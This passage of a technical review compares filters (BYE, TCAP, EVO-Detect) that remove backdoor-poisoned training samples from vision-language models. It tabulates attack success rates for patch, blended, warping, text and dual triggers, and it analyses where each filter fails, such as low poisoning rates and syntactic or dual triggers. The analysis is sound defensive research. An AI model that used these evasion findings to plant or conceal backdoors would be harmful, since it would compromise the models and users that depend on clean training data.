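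### Blended triggers on other datasets

Liu and colleagues also tried BYE against Blend on four more datasets. The table gives the attack success rate without a defence and after filtering with BYE:

| Dataset | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 93.6 → 91.4% | 96.0 → 100% | 86.2 → 72.4% |
| PhD | 85.3 → 14.4% | 94.8 → 100% | 87.7 → 64.4% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 91.2 → 100% | 100 → 100% | 98.9 → 67.3% |
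| Recap-COCO (captions) | 90.2 → 54.1% | 92.8 → 94.1% | 93.5 → 87.4% |
| SEED-Bench (general questions) | 94.1 → 63.6% | 96.3 → 95.4% | 97.4 → 47.1% |

The filter did remove most of the Blend backdoor on PhD with InternVL2.5, though clean accuracy also fell from 89.0% to 82.4%. On DocVQA with the same model, it made things worse, with the clean score falling from 57.2 to 13.8. This looks like a milder form of the reversal on LLaVA-NeXT.

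The attack success rate can fall even when BYE fails to single out the poisoned samples. On ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, the rate fell by 14 points even though filtering slightly raised the poisoning rate. BYE had discarded more than half of the data, so the model was trained on fewer than half as many poisoned samples.

### Why the models might differ

Liu and colleagues don't test why BYE handles patches well on InternVL2.5 and badly on the other two models. The explanations below are conjecture, though some have indirect support.

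Image size could explain the split among ordinary samples on Qwen3-VL. Jiang and colleagues mention that the InternVL and Qwen-VL families accept images at varying resolutions, and LLaVA-NeXT cuts large images into tiles that it encodes separately. The two bell curves may therefore separate large images, which have more tokens, from small ones, rather than poisoned samples from clean ones. Tiling can also show the model the trigger twice, once in a tile and once in a reduced copy of the whole image, which would divide the attention between two places. But tiling can't be the whole explanation, because InternVL2.5 also uses tiles and BYE works on that model when the trigger is a patch.

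Token merging, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use, is another possible explanation. When a model combines neighbouring image tokens, a small patch may share a token with its surroundings and be less distinct. But merging also means the trigger occupies fewer tokens, and a model could still put most of its attention on a single merged token. InternVL2.5 also merges tokens.

Attention sinks could lower the entropy of clean samples. If a few background tokens already take most of the image attention in every picture, a trigger can't lower the entropy as much. Sinks depend partly on the underlying language model, so they could affect the three models differently. A researcher could test this by leaving the sink tokens out of the entropy calculation and checking whether BYE improves.

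The backdoor might also work through only a few attention heads, in which case BYE's averaging would dilute the signal. TCAP provides some evidence for this. When Liu and colleagues averaged the heads instead of keeping them separate, TCAP's F1 against Blend on LLaVA-NeXT fell from 98.9% to 22.3%. But TCAP measures attention to the system instructions, so the result doesn't show that keeping the heads separate would make an entropy filter work.

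Finally, the newer models may show the attention stealing that Zhang and colleagues describe without attention collapsing within the image. Their defence worked on Qwen3-VL, but they didn't measure entropy within the image, so collapse could have happened in that model too.

It's also unclear which model the LLaVA-NeXT results describe. Liu and colleagues give its size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 7 billion in another, and they cite the paper on a related model, LLaVA-OneVision. Anyone explaining the results by the model's design would first need to know which model it was. The three models also had different learning rates, so some differences between them may not come from the architecture.

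### Later work by the BYE group

As of October 2026, Rong and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the re-test or a version of BYE for global triggers. Two later papers involving Rong took other approaches. PurMM covers only local triggers. Jiang and colleagues justify this by arguing that local triggers are more direct and effective than global ones, but Blend's high success rates in the re-test make that a weak reason to leave global triggers out.

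The *Semantic Insensitivity* paper does cover Blend, but with a different signal. Its method, Trap on Text, replaces every token of a user's question with a random one and compares the model's answers to the two versions. It flags the input if the answers share a phrase and the model's confidence barely changes. Rong and colleagues report that this cut Blend's success rate from over 99% to 0% on ScienceQA and IconQA for both LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5. Trap on Text checks inputs to a trained model, so it leaves the poisoned samples in the training data and the backdoor in the model. The experiments don't include LLaVA-NeXT or Qwen3-VL, the two models on which BYE had trouble with patches.

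## Filtering by how attention is shared among instructions, image and question

BYE measures how attention is spread within the image. TCAP (Tri-Component Attention Profiling), which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses a coarser measure, which is how each attention head divides its attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. A trigger that covers four squares, the whole image or only some words of the question could disturb that division, so TCAP might catch triggers that entropy does not reveal.

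### One head's attention in three parts

TCAP counts all the markers of the model's chat template as system instructions, even the ones directly before and after the user's question. For each head, TCAP adds up the attention weights aᵢ that the first generated token gives to the tokens in each part c:

α_c = Σ aᵢ, summed over the tokens i in part c

The three parts cover the whole input, so α_sys + α_vis + α_txt = 1. For the ScienceQA map, a head might give 50% of its attention to the instructions, 30% to the map and 20% to the question.

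Despite its name, TCAP uses only the first of these shares, α_sys, to find poisoned samples. Liu and colleagues reason that an attacker can alter the image and the question but not the instructions, so the instructions are a stable reference. This share can also reveal several kinds of trigger, because a head attends less to the instructions when it attends more to either a black square or a suspicious word.

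The instructions' share of the attention can change even though the instructions are constant. Suppose the exponentiated scores behind a head's attention weights add up to 50 for the instructions, 30 for the image and 20 for the question. If another sample has a larger image with twice as many similar tokens, the image's total rises to 60 and the instructions' share falls from 50% to about 38%, without any trigger. A long question would have a similar effect. The claim that α_sys is uncorrupted by noise in the input is therefore too strong.

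### Two opposite shifts

Liu and colleagues found that, on triggered inputs, a few heads in the deeper layers divide their attention very differently from usual, a pattern they call attention allocation divergence. Some of these heads shift attention from the instructions to the image, particularly to the area containing the trigger. Others focus on the instructions and place almost no attention on the image.

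Their clearest evidence is a plot of α_sys for one head of each kind. Clean samples form a dense cluster, and poisoned samples lie in regions separate from it. The first kind of shift also has a precedent in text models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes heads in backdoored models that focus on the trigger words regardless of what the rest of the text means.

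Liu and colleagues' explanation for the two shifts is more speculative. They think the first kind of head has to suppress the instructions to get around safety rules. The second kind, they think, no longer needs the image because the trigger's information is already in the model's intermediate vectors, and it uses the instructions to keep the output coherent. They didn't test this by switching off either kind of head.

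The safety part fits their experiments poorly. The instructions they list for their datasets concern the form of the answer, such as replying with only the option's letter. "Backdoor Attack!" breaks that instruction, so ignoring it could help the attack, but the instructions contain no safety rule to override. Some heads may also shift attention to the instructions because these include the start-of-sequence marker, a common attention sink that can absorb a head's attention when a triggered image contains nothing useful to it.

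The attacker's phrase could account for part of the divergence. In ScienceQA, every clean answer is a single letter, while every poisoned answer is the same two-word phrase. Zhang and colleagues traced the likely answer through the layers of a backdoored LLaVA model and found that it changed to the attacker's phrase between layers 24 and 32. TCAP takes its heads from the last eight layers, where a model may already be computing a phrase instead of a letter. That would explain why such different triggers leave similar traces, since they all lead to the same output. An attack that targeted another option letter might leave a weaker trace, but all TCAP experiments use "Backdoor Attack!" as the target.

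### From shares to suspicious heads

The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset, run it on every training sample, and record how each head divides its attention at the first generated token.
2. For every head in the last eight layers, rescale the instruction shares so that they run from 0 to 1.
3. Fit mixtures of one to five bell curves to each head's shares and keep the best mixture.
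4. Divide the curves into a minority group and a background group, and calculate how well the two are separated.
5. Select the ten heads with the best separation.
6. Let each of these heads vote on every sample.
7. Combine the votes and remove the samples that are more likely poisoned than clean.
8. Fine-tune the model again on the remaining samples.

The rescaling in step 2 subtracts the smallest share and divides by the range. If a head's shares run from 0.08 to 0.62, a share of 0.35 becomes (0.35 − 0.08) / 0.54 = 0.5. This keeps the fitting software numerically stable and doesn't change the shape of the distribution.

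BYE always fits two curves, but clean samples alone may form a lopsided distribution or several clusters. TCAP can use several curves for the clean samples and still have one left for the poison. To choose the number, Liu and colleagues cite Akaike's criterion, which selects the mixture with the lowest value of

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the mixture. Each extra curve adds three parameters (a centre, a width and a weight), so it has to raise ln L by more than 3. With thousands of samples, even a slight departure from a bell shape can be enough.

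The separation score in step 4 is

SS = 1 / (∫ min(f_t(x), f_b(x)) dx + ε)

where f_t is the sum of the weighted curves in the minority group, f_b is the same sum for the background, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The integral is the area under both sums at once. Suppose that one curve holds 90% of the samples, another holds 10%, and both have the same standard deviation. If their centres are 4 standard deviations apart, the overlap is 0.012 and the score is about 82. At 5 standard deviations, the overlap is 0.0034 and the score about 290.

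TCAP assumes that the minority group is the poisoned one, whether poison raises or lowers the share. The paper doesn't specify how to divide three or more curves into the two groups, so anyone rebuilding the filter from the description would have to choose a method.

Read literally, the pseudocode for the last step continues training the model that has already learned the backdoor. As with BYE, restarting from the original model would be safer.

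### Ten noisy voters

In step 6, a head votes "poisoned" if the mixture gives a sample more than a 0.01% probability of belonging to the minority group. This threshold is so low that, in the example with centres 5 standard deviations apart, any sample more than 1.1 standard deviations from the clean centre towards the poisoned centre gets a vote, including about 14% of the clean samples. The next step must therefore determine which heads' votes are reliable.

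TCAP does this with the Dawid-Skene model, a method from 1979 for estimating how often different observers make mistakes when nobody knows the right answers. It gives each head a sensitivity ψ (how often it votes "poisoned" on poisoned samples) and a specificity η (how often it votes "clean" on clean ones). If a share r of the dataset is poisoned, the odds that a particular sample is poisoned are

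odds = r/(1 − r) × Π ψ/(1 − η) × Π (1 − ψ)/η

The first product runs over the heads that voted "poisoned" and the second over those that voted "clean".

Take three heads and a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Head | Sensitivity | Specificity | A "poisoned" vote multiplies the odds by | A "clean" vote multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 99% | 95 | 0.051 |
| B | 80% | 95% | 16 | 0.21 |
| C | 60% | 70% | 2 | 0.57 |

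The odds that a map is poisoned start at 1/9. If only head A votes "poisoned", the odds become 1/9 × 95 × 0.21 × 0.57 ≈ 1.27, a probability of 56%, so TCAP removes the map even though two of the three heads voted "clean". If B and C vote "poisoned" and A votes "clean", the odds become 1/9 × 0.051 × 16 × 2 ≈ 0.18, a probability of 15%, and the map stays in the dataset.

In a dataset of 1,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, a simple majority vote of these three heads would on average catch 90 poisoned samples and remove 16 clean ones. The weighted vote would catch 95 and remove 9 clean ones.

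A provider doesn't know the sensitivities and specificities in advance, so the method estimates them, as *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) explains. The method starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counting how often each voter agrees with it. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability for every sample, then uses the probabilities to update the rates, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing. In the example, the first count puts C's specificity at about 72%, compared with 98% for A and 96% for B, so C's "poisoned" votes lose influence immediately. A's sensitivity starts too low, at 85%, and rises in later rounds.

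The calculation multiplies the heads' evidence, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. Sinha and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for crowd workers who don't know one another. It is much less plausible for heads in the same model, because they all process the same input and a large image or long question may affect them in the same way.

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) examines what goes wrong when voters make the same mistakes. Two voters who often agree are probably both accurate, but only if their errors are independent. If they share errors, the method can badly misjudge how reliable they are. For example, if six of TCAP's ten heads reacted to long questions and four to the trigger, the method could rate the six as the reliable ones. The paper also notes that the result depends heavily on the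 starting point, which in this case would be a majority that is already wrong. It proposes a way to detect groups of dependent voters from the votes alone, which could be worth trying on attention heads.

### Results on the blended trigger

Liu and colleagues tested TCAP on the three models and five datasets of their BYE re-test, again with 10% of the samples poisoned. The table shows clean performance before and after TCAP, followed by what remained of an ASR that had been at least 85% in every case:

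| Dataset | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 96.9 → 96.9, ASR 0.2% | 89.2 → 89.4, ASR 0.1% | 96.6 → 96.7, ASR 15.6% |
| PhD | 89.0 → 89.1, ASR 0% | 87.8 → 87.2, ASR 0.7% | 89.8 → 90.3, ASR 0% |
| DocVQA | 57.2 → 60.1, ASR 2.8% | 31.7 → 31.4, ASR 2.6% | 89.1 → 90.6, ASR 0.3% |
| Recap-COCO | 65.4 → 61.2, ASR 0.2% | 64.0 → 64.5, ASR 3.4% | 62.6 → 65.9, ASR 0% |
| SEED-Bench | 77.8 → 78.2, ASR 0% | 72.1 → 72.2, ASR 6.2% | 80.4 → 81.3, ASR 0.4% |

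CP is the CIDEr score on Recap-COCO, how closely the spelling of the model's answer matches the correct one on DocVQA, and accuracy on the rest. It falls by more than a point only for InternVL2.5 on captions.

The largest remaining ASR, 15.6% for Qwen3-VL on ScienceQA, is surprising because TCAP found 93% of the poisoned samples there. It missed about 43, or 0.8% of the remaining data. Either those 43 kept the backdoor partly working, or some of it survived from the first round of training. Huang and colleagues later got much weaker results with TCAP on the same model and dataset, where Blend still succeeded 56.7% of the time and HiddenKiller 97.8%.

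Besides BYE and random dropping, the comparison includes SampDetox, which cleans images instead of selecting samples. In *SampDetox*, Yang, Jia and colleagues observe that light noise destroys faint triggers, and that triggers that withstand it tend to be easy to see. Their method adds light noise to the whole image and restores it with a diffusion model. It then compares the restored image with the original, because this process usually alters a conspicuous trigger. Where the two differ, it adds stronger noise and restores the image again.

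SampDetox did badly in the TCAP experiments. Blend's ASR stayed between 67% and 90%, and InternVL2.5's accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 96.9% to 75.3%. But Yang and colleagues designed SampDetox for someone who can only send images to another company's image classifier and has no access to the training data or the model's parameters. Like ZIP in the BYE experiments, it is at a disadvantage when compared with a filter that has access to both.

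### Weaker results on waves, warping and fine frequencies

The tests with other image triggers used only ScienceQA. Each entry gives precision and recall:

| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 100 / 100% | 100 / 99.8% | 97.2 / 95.7% |
| Blend | 100 / 96.7% | 100 / 97.7% | 97.2 / 93.0% |
| SIG | 100 / 85.4% | 98.8 / 82.2% | 97.6 / 78.1% |
| WaNet | 99.0 / 99.4% | 97.6 / 70.2% | 97.1 / 90.0% |
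| FTrojan | 89.9 / 81.0% | 87.3 / 89.2% | 88.3 / 78.2% |

These results are far better than BYE's on the same attacks. The F1 score never drops below 81%, and precision is high enough that the customer would lose few good samples.

TCAP's weakness is recall. It misses roughly 135 of the 620 poisoned samples for each of SIG and FTrojan on Qwen3-VL, and about 185 for WaNet on LLaVA-NeXT. With Blend on Qwen3-VL, it missed only a third as many, yet the ASR was 15.6%. For SIG, WaNet and FTrojan, Liu and colleagues report only detection results, not the ASR before filtering or after retraining. The missed samples may be ones the model never learned to react to, as seemed likely for BYE, and may do little harm.

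Text triggers give a similar split between an easy case and a hard one. TCAP found every sample that began with "Hello!" on ScienceQA, with no false alarms on any of the three models, and ASR after retraining was 0%. For HiddenKiller, which changes the structure of the sentence, the tests used PhD:

| Model | F1 | ASR after retraining | CP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 83.7% |
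| LLaVA-NeXT | 93.0% | 6.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.9% | 0% | 90.1% |

Liu and colleagues call this a significant reduction, but they don't give the attack success rate without the defense for either text attack. They describe the divergence as a universal fingerprint of backdoors, although they didn't test any trigger that requires both an image component and a text component.

### Lower poisoning rates

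A further experiment varied the poisoning rate on ScienceQA with LLaVA-NeXT:

| Poisoning rate | Patch: F1 | SIG: precision / recall | SIG: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.7% | 92.4 / 94.3% | 93.3% |
| 15% | 99.4% | 99.8 / 92.7% | 96.1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 98.8 / 82.2% | 89.7% |
| 5% | 100% | 81.2 / 82.4% | 81.8% |

The patch remains easy to find. For SIG, the paper's text reports F1 scores above 92% at rates of 10% to 20%, but this is wrong for the 10% rate. It also describes false positives at the 5% rate as minimal, although nearly one in five of the removed samples is clean.

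A rate of 5% still means about 310 poisoned samples. The text trigger in *BackdoorVLM* worked with about 200, a rate of 1%, so an attacker could stay well below the range in which anyone has tested TCAP.

### What each part contributes

To see which parts of the method matter, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured F1 against Blend:

| Version | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
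|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.3% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Average of all heads in each layer | 43.0% | 22.3% | 15.3% |
| Heads from all layers | 67.2% | 31.9% | 11.0% |
| Always two bell curves | 65.6% | 48.5% | 54.3% |
| Simple average of the votes | 51.7% | 63.1% | 63.0% |

Every part seems necessary, and keeping the attention heads separate makes a large difference on all three models. The simple average probably does badly partly because the threshold for a vote is so low.

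The table gives an F1 of 31.9% for Blend on LLaVA-NeXT when TCAP searches all the layers, but a separate experiment in the same paper, on the number of layers, gives 89.9%. The two seem to be the same test, because the other Blend results in that experiment match those for LLaVA-NeXT. It's therefore unclear whether restricting the search to deep layers is essential for Blend or merely helpful.

Restricting the search to the last eight layers was essential for SIG, where it raised F1 from 13.7% with all layers to 89.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the divergence occurs mainly in deep layers and that shallow ones add noise. But searching all the layers of a 32-layer model also raises the number of candidate heads from 256 to 1,024, so heads that separate the samples for some unrelated reason are more likely to reach the top ten.

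Using too few layers can also fail. When TCAP used only the last two, F1 fell to 0.17% for the patch but was still 95.2% for Blend. Precision for the patch was 0.11% and recall was 0.33%, so TCAP must have removed around 1,800 samples, of which about two were poisoned.

### Settings chosen with the answers at hand

Liu and colleagues write in the conference's lay summary that TCAP works without clean data, human labels or external supervision. As with BYE, that is true of running the filter, but they used poison labels to compare the settings they recommend. The matching results suggest that these comparisons also used LLaVA-NeXT on ScienceQA, one of the model and dataset combinations in the main tests.

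BYE worked about equally well over a broad range of thresholds, but TCAP is much more sensitive to the number of heads:

| Heads | Patch: F1 | Blend: F1 | SIG: precision / recall | SIG: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.3% | 81.4% | 2.65 / 0.98% | 1.43% |
| 6 | 93.2% | 92.2% | 2.65 / 0.98% | 1.43% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 71.9 / 54.7% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.8 / 82.2% | 89.74% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 69.6 / 93.1% | 79.7% |
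| 14 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 67.3 / 90.2% | 77.1% |

For the patch and Blend, using 8 to 14 heads works well. For SIG, the F1 score rises from 1.43% with 6 heads to 89.74% with 10, then falls with 12. A provider without labels wouldn't notice that it had picked a bad number of heads.

The same settings carried over to other models. With 10 heads, F1 for SIG was 92.1% on InternVL2.5 and 86.8% on Qwen3-VL, and filtering nearly always reduced Blend's ASR to a low level on the other datasets. These results make it unlikely that 10 heads works well on only one model, though that number might not suit a new trigger or a dataset with a different mix of tasks.

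The threshold for a vote matters far less. When Liu and colleagues varied it from 0.001% to 1%, F1 for SIG stayed between 87.8% and 89.7%. Recall fell only from 82.2% to 81.5%, although they write that stricter thresholds cause a significant drop.

### Tiny groups get high scores

The failure with 4 and 6 heads is also odd because TCAP found fewer poisoned samples than random selection would have. Recall of 0.98% and precision of 2.65% imply that it removed about 230 samples, of which about 6 were poisoned. A random 230 would have contained about 23. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to having too few heads to cover both kinds of shift, especially for complex triggers. That could explain why TCAP missed poisoned samples, but not why it did worse than chance.

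The separation score offers a better explanation. The overlap between the two groups can't be larger than the minority group itself. If the minority curves hold a share w of the samples, then

∫ min(f_t, f_b) dx ≤ ∫ f_t dx = w

and the score is at least 1/(w + ε). Suppose that the mixture fitted to one head devotes a curve to six unusual samples out of ScienceQA's 6,218, or about 0.1%. If ε is negligible, the score is at least 1,000, even if that curve lies right in the middle of the clean samples and separates nothing. A poisoned group with 10% of the samples needs to be about 5.8 standard deviations from the clean group to reach the same score. At 4 standard deviations, which would be good enough to catch most of the poison, it scores 82 and ranks far below.

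The fitting step adds a curve whenever doing so improves the fit enough, and attention shares rarely follow a bell curve, so small stray curves are likely to be common. The score therefore favours heads with a small minority group, whether or not that group is poisoned.

The SIG results fit this account. The combined vote of the six top-ranked heads missed the poison, so most of those heads probably hadn't separated it out. The heads that responded to SIG were apparently ranked mostly between seventh and tenth, so the vote recovered only when TCAP included them. The evidence is a little shaky because some values repeat. The rows for 4 and 6 heads are identical, and SIG precision and recall are the same for 12 heads as for a search limited to the last four layers. This can happen when the same heads dominate the vote, but the repeated values could also be copying errors.

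Dividing the overlap by w would remove the advantage of small groups. The result would always lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for the stray curve that separates nothing and about 0.12 for the poisoned group 4 standard deviations away. Dividing by w would also give TCAP a natural minimum standard for its heads, which it currently lacks. BYE uses no layers if none separates the samples well enough, whereas TCAP takes the ten best heads however poor they are, and would probably do so on a dataset with no poison in it. Nobody appears to have tried this change.

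## Filtering by how the first few output tokens develop

BYE and TCAP both measure at the first generated token. EVO-Detect, which Huang and colleagues are due to present at ACM Multimedia in November 2026, follows the model over the first five tokens. It also compares the model's output probabilities with and without the image or the question. The method is based on the idea that a backdoor has to keep the model on the attacker's text for several tokens, and that this text depends almost entirely on the trigger.

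The provider otherwise follows the same steps as with BYE and TCAP, from the first fine-tuning on the suspect dataset to retraining on the remaining samples.

### Attention over five tokens

At each step t, EVO-Detect takes the attention weights A from the model's last layer and calculates three numbers, each averaged over the heads:

aₜ = (attention to the image tokens) / (attention to all tokens)

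eₜ = −Σⱼ Aⱼ ln Aⱼ

sₜ = cosine similarity between the weights at step t and those at step t − 1

The first number is the image's share of the attention. The second is the entropy of the attention across all tokens, not just image tokens. The third measures how consistently a head attends to the same tokens. It is close to 1 when the attention stays on the same tokens and lower when it moves, and it is available only from the second step on. Over five steps, each number forms a short series, which Huang and colleagues call a trajectory.

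These measures are coarse. The image share doesn't distinguish the system instructions from the question, so a text trigger that shifts attention from the instructions to the question leaves it unchanged. Liu and colleagues also found that a trigger makes some heads attend more to the image and others less, so averaging over heads can cancel out the two shifts.

### Removing the image or the question

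The other branch runs the model three times: on the full input, on the text alone and on the image alone. This gives three sets of probabilities for the next token, p_full, p_txt and p_img. EVO-Detect compares them with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which for two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2 is

JS(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and √(ln 2), about 0.83, for distributions that have no token in common. (The paper uses both "distance" and "divergence". The divergence is the same quantity without the square root.)

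At each step, the filter calculates

D_txt = JS(p_full, p_txt)

D_img = JS(p_full, p_img)

g = D_img − D_txt

D_txt is large when removing the image changes the prediction, and D_img is large when removing the question does. Their difference, g, is the contribution gap. A strongly negative gap means the prediction depends mainly on the image, and a strongly positive one means it depends mainly on the text.

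Take the map from ScienceQA again, with invented probabilities for the first token:

| Input | Correct letter | Wrong letters | "Backdoor" | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean map, full input | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean map, text alone | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean map, image alone | 20% | 30% | 0% | 50% |
| Map with black square, full input | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98% | 0% |
| Map with black square, text alone | 25% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
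| Map with black square, image alone | 2.5% | 7.5% | 90% | 0% |

If the three wrong letters are equally likely within each row, the clean map has D_txt = 0.49 and D_img = 0.57. The model needs both the map and the question, and the gap is only 0.08. With the black square, D_txt rises to 0.80, because without the image the model goes back to guessing letters. D_img falls to 0.12, because the square produces "Backdoor" whatever the question is. The gap falls to −0.68, whereas a text trigger would raise it.

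A dual trigger is harder to see in the gap. Suppose that the full input gives "Backdoor" 98% as before, but that each half of the trigger does nothing alone, so the other two runs look like those of the clean map. D_txt is then 0.80 and D_img 0.81, which leaves a gap of almost exactly zero. The two distances are both unusually large, however, and Huang and colleagues add a further measure for this case:

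i = D_txt + D_img − JS(p_txt, p_img)

The value of i is high when the full input leads to an answer that neither half suggests. In the example, i is 1.14 for the dual trigger and 0.58 for the clean map.

The paper does not specify how the text-only and image-only runs continue after the first token, so anyone rebuilding the filter would have to choose. If they continue from the full run's words, all three runs will predict "Attack" after "Backdoor" and the distances will shrink. If each run continues from its own words, the distances can stay large.

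### Clean references and harmless controls

A gap of −0.68 means little until the provider knows what gap is normal for the task. EVO-Detect gets this from a pool of clean samples. For every trajectory, it takes the median over the pool at each step and measures how far a suspect sample departs from it on average:

d = (1/n) Σₜ |φₜ − median φₜ|

Here φ is any of the trajectories and n is the number of steps. Suppose the clean medians of the gap are 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, and the poisoned map's gaps are −0.68, −0.52, −0.46, −0.42 and −0.37. The departures are 0.76, 0.57, 0.50, 0.46 and 0.41, and their average is d = 0.54.

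For the gap, the filter also records the size of the average signed departure, the share of steps at which the gap is clearly negative, and the share at which it is clearly positive. The filter therefore uses nine measures, three from attention and six from the output probabilities, plus a tenth when it uses i.

Harmless samples can be unusual too, because a photograph is blurry or a question is oddly worded. EVO-Detect therefore calculates the same measures on a second pool, the controls, which contains harmless but altered samples such as images with added noise. The baseline c for each measure is the value that 90% of the controls stay below. A suspect sample with measure m gets the score

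T = min( κ, max(0, m − γc) / c )

where γ is a safety margin of at least 1 and κ is a cap that keeps one extreme measure from deciding the outcome. (A small constant replaces c when c is close to zero.) With c = 0.20 and γ = 1.2, the poisoned map scores (0.54 − 0.24)/0.20 = 1.5. A clean but unusual map with a departure of 0.23 scores zero.

The final score S is a weighted average of the T values that gives the attention and probability branches equal weight. If the T values average 0.3 for attention and 1.3 for probabilities, S is 0.8. The filter removes the sample if S exceeds the 90th percentile of the control scores.

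Four of the six probability measures come from the gap, so it accounts for a third of the total weight, even though it may be of little use for detecting a dual trigger. About one control in ten will exceed the threshold. If ordinary training samples scored as high as the controls, the filter would discard a tenth of the good data, and at a poisoning rate of 10% its F1 could not exceed 69%. The filter therefore works well only if ordinary samples score lower than the controls.

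### What the two pools demand

BYE and TCAP need only the suspect dataset and the model. EVO-Detect also needs the clean pool, which had 64 samples in the main tests, and the control pool, for which Huang and colleagues don't give a size. They describe the result as unsupervised detection, which is true in that nobody labels the suspect samples, but someone still has to confirm that the samples in the clean pool are clean.

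The number of clean samples isn't critical. With pools of 16, 32 and 64 samples, F1 was 89.7% to 90.8% for text triggers, 89.3% to 92.3% for the patch and 83.6% to 90.6% for dual triggers. Huang and colleagues also put poisoned samples into the clean pool. When these made up at most 5% of the pool, or about three of 64 samples, results were stable for the text trigger and the patch but got gradually worse for Blend and the dual trigger. Results got much worse mainly at 10%.

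That is a surprisingly low breaking point for a method that uses medians, since six odd samples among 64 barely move a median. The baselines and the threshold are more fragile because they sit at the 90% mark of the controls, so if a tenth of the controls are poisoned, the poisoned samples begin to determine those values. If Huang and colleagues made their controls by altering images from the clean pool, any poison in that pool would carry over to the controls and could have caused the deterioration they saw. The paper doesn't settle whether this happened.

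A provider can't meet the requirement by drawing 64 samples at random from the customer's data. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about six of them would be poisoned on average, which is the level at which the filter deteriorated. A person could check 64 samples quickly but would probably miss a slight warp or a faint overlay. Collecting the samples from a source the attacker can't reach would be safer, although they still have to resemble the customer's task.

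Another problem is that the control pool depends on the type of trigger. For image triggers, the controls are harmless image alterations, while for text triggers they are "visual negatives", meant to stop purely visual differences from raising the score. Huang and colleagues also describe the score as a measure for auditing dual triggers. A provider that doesn't know which type of trigger to expect would presumably have to run several audits and remove every sample that any of them flags, so false alarms would add up. The experiments report each kind of attack separately and don't show how many false alarms a combined audit would produce.

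### Results by kind of trigger

Huang and colleagues tested six attacks on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5 with four datasets: ScienceQA, IconQA, Flickr30k and a version of the COCO photo collection with new captions. After filtering and retraining, the averages over datasets and models were:

| Defence | Image triggers: ASR | Text triggers: ASR | Dual triggers: ASR | CP, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
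| None | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 74.9 |
| ZIP | 72.7% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 74.0 |
| SentiNet | 63.1% | 14.3% | 53.1% | 67.4 |
| BYE | 69.7% | 83.4% | 81.3% | 70.0 |
| TCAP | 36.0% | 43.4% | 71.8% | 70.7 |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 74.4 |

The work on BYE and TCAP has no results comparable to the dual-trigger column. A filter also has to keep samples that carry only half of a dual trigger, because their answers are still normal. On COCO with Qwen3-VL, these samples scored almost the same as clean ones.

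ScienceQA was harder for EVO-Detect than the averages suggest:

| Trigger | Qwen3-VL: ASR after EVO-Detect / TCAP / BYE | InternVL2.5: ASR after EVO-Detect / TCAP / BYE |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 2.0 / 13.8 / 41.8% | 2.0 / 26.4 / 83.5% |
| Blend | 2.0 / 56.7 / 45.6% | 1.0 / 41.1 / 82.2% |
| WaNet | 0 / 81.1 / 30.0% | 2.0 / 58.3 / 80.0% |
| Text prefix | 16.0 / 21.4 / 68.2% | 11.0 / 19.3 / 88.1% |
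| HiddenKiller | 17.0 / 97.8 / 74.2% | 14.0 / 71.4 / 86.2% |
| Dual | 14.2 / 84.6 / 63.1% | 9.2 / 68.8 / 83.2% |

Image triggers almost stop working, but text triggers still work on 11% to 17% of inputs. The average over all four datasets is 4.1%, so the other three must average below 1%. Accuracy on ordinary questions mostly stays within a few points of the undefended model, except under WaNet, where it drops from 89.8% to 80.0% on Qwen3-VL and from 88.5% to 82.9% on InternVL2.5.

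Detection scores are less impressive than the success rates. On ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, F1 is 87.3% for the text prefix and 77.2% for HiddenKiller, so the filter must miss a fair number of poisoned samples, remove a fair number of clean ones, or both. TCAP scores 81.0% on the prefix but only 4.2% on HiddenKiller. BYE scores 42.0% and 35.9%, although it measures only attention to the image and neither trigger changes the image.

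Against text triggers on ScienceQA, the baseline SentiNet leaves attack success rates between 0% and 12%, lower than EVO-Detect's. This is odd because SentiNet searches for suspicious regions of an image. It also cuts accuracy to between 55.6% and 70%, so it may simply have damaged the model's answers in general.

### One token against five

To test whether the extra tokens matter, Huang and colleagues varied the length of the window on ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL:

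| Tokens | Image trigger: F1 / ASR | Text trigger: F1 / ASR | Dual trigger: F1 / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6 / 85.8% | 18.9 / 89.4% | 22.7 / 87.0% |
| 3 | 42.7 / 72.2% | 65.4 / 48.3% | 64.2 / 50.4% |
| 5 | 96.6 / 2.0% | 87.3 / 16.0% | 82.9 / 14.2% |
| 7 | 92.1 / 1.0% | 86.6 / 14.0% | 83.6 / 19.0% |

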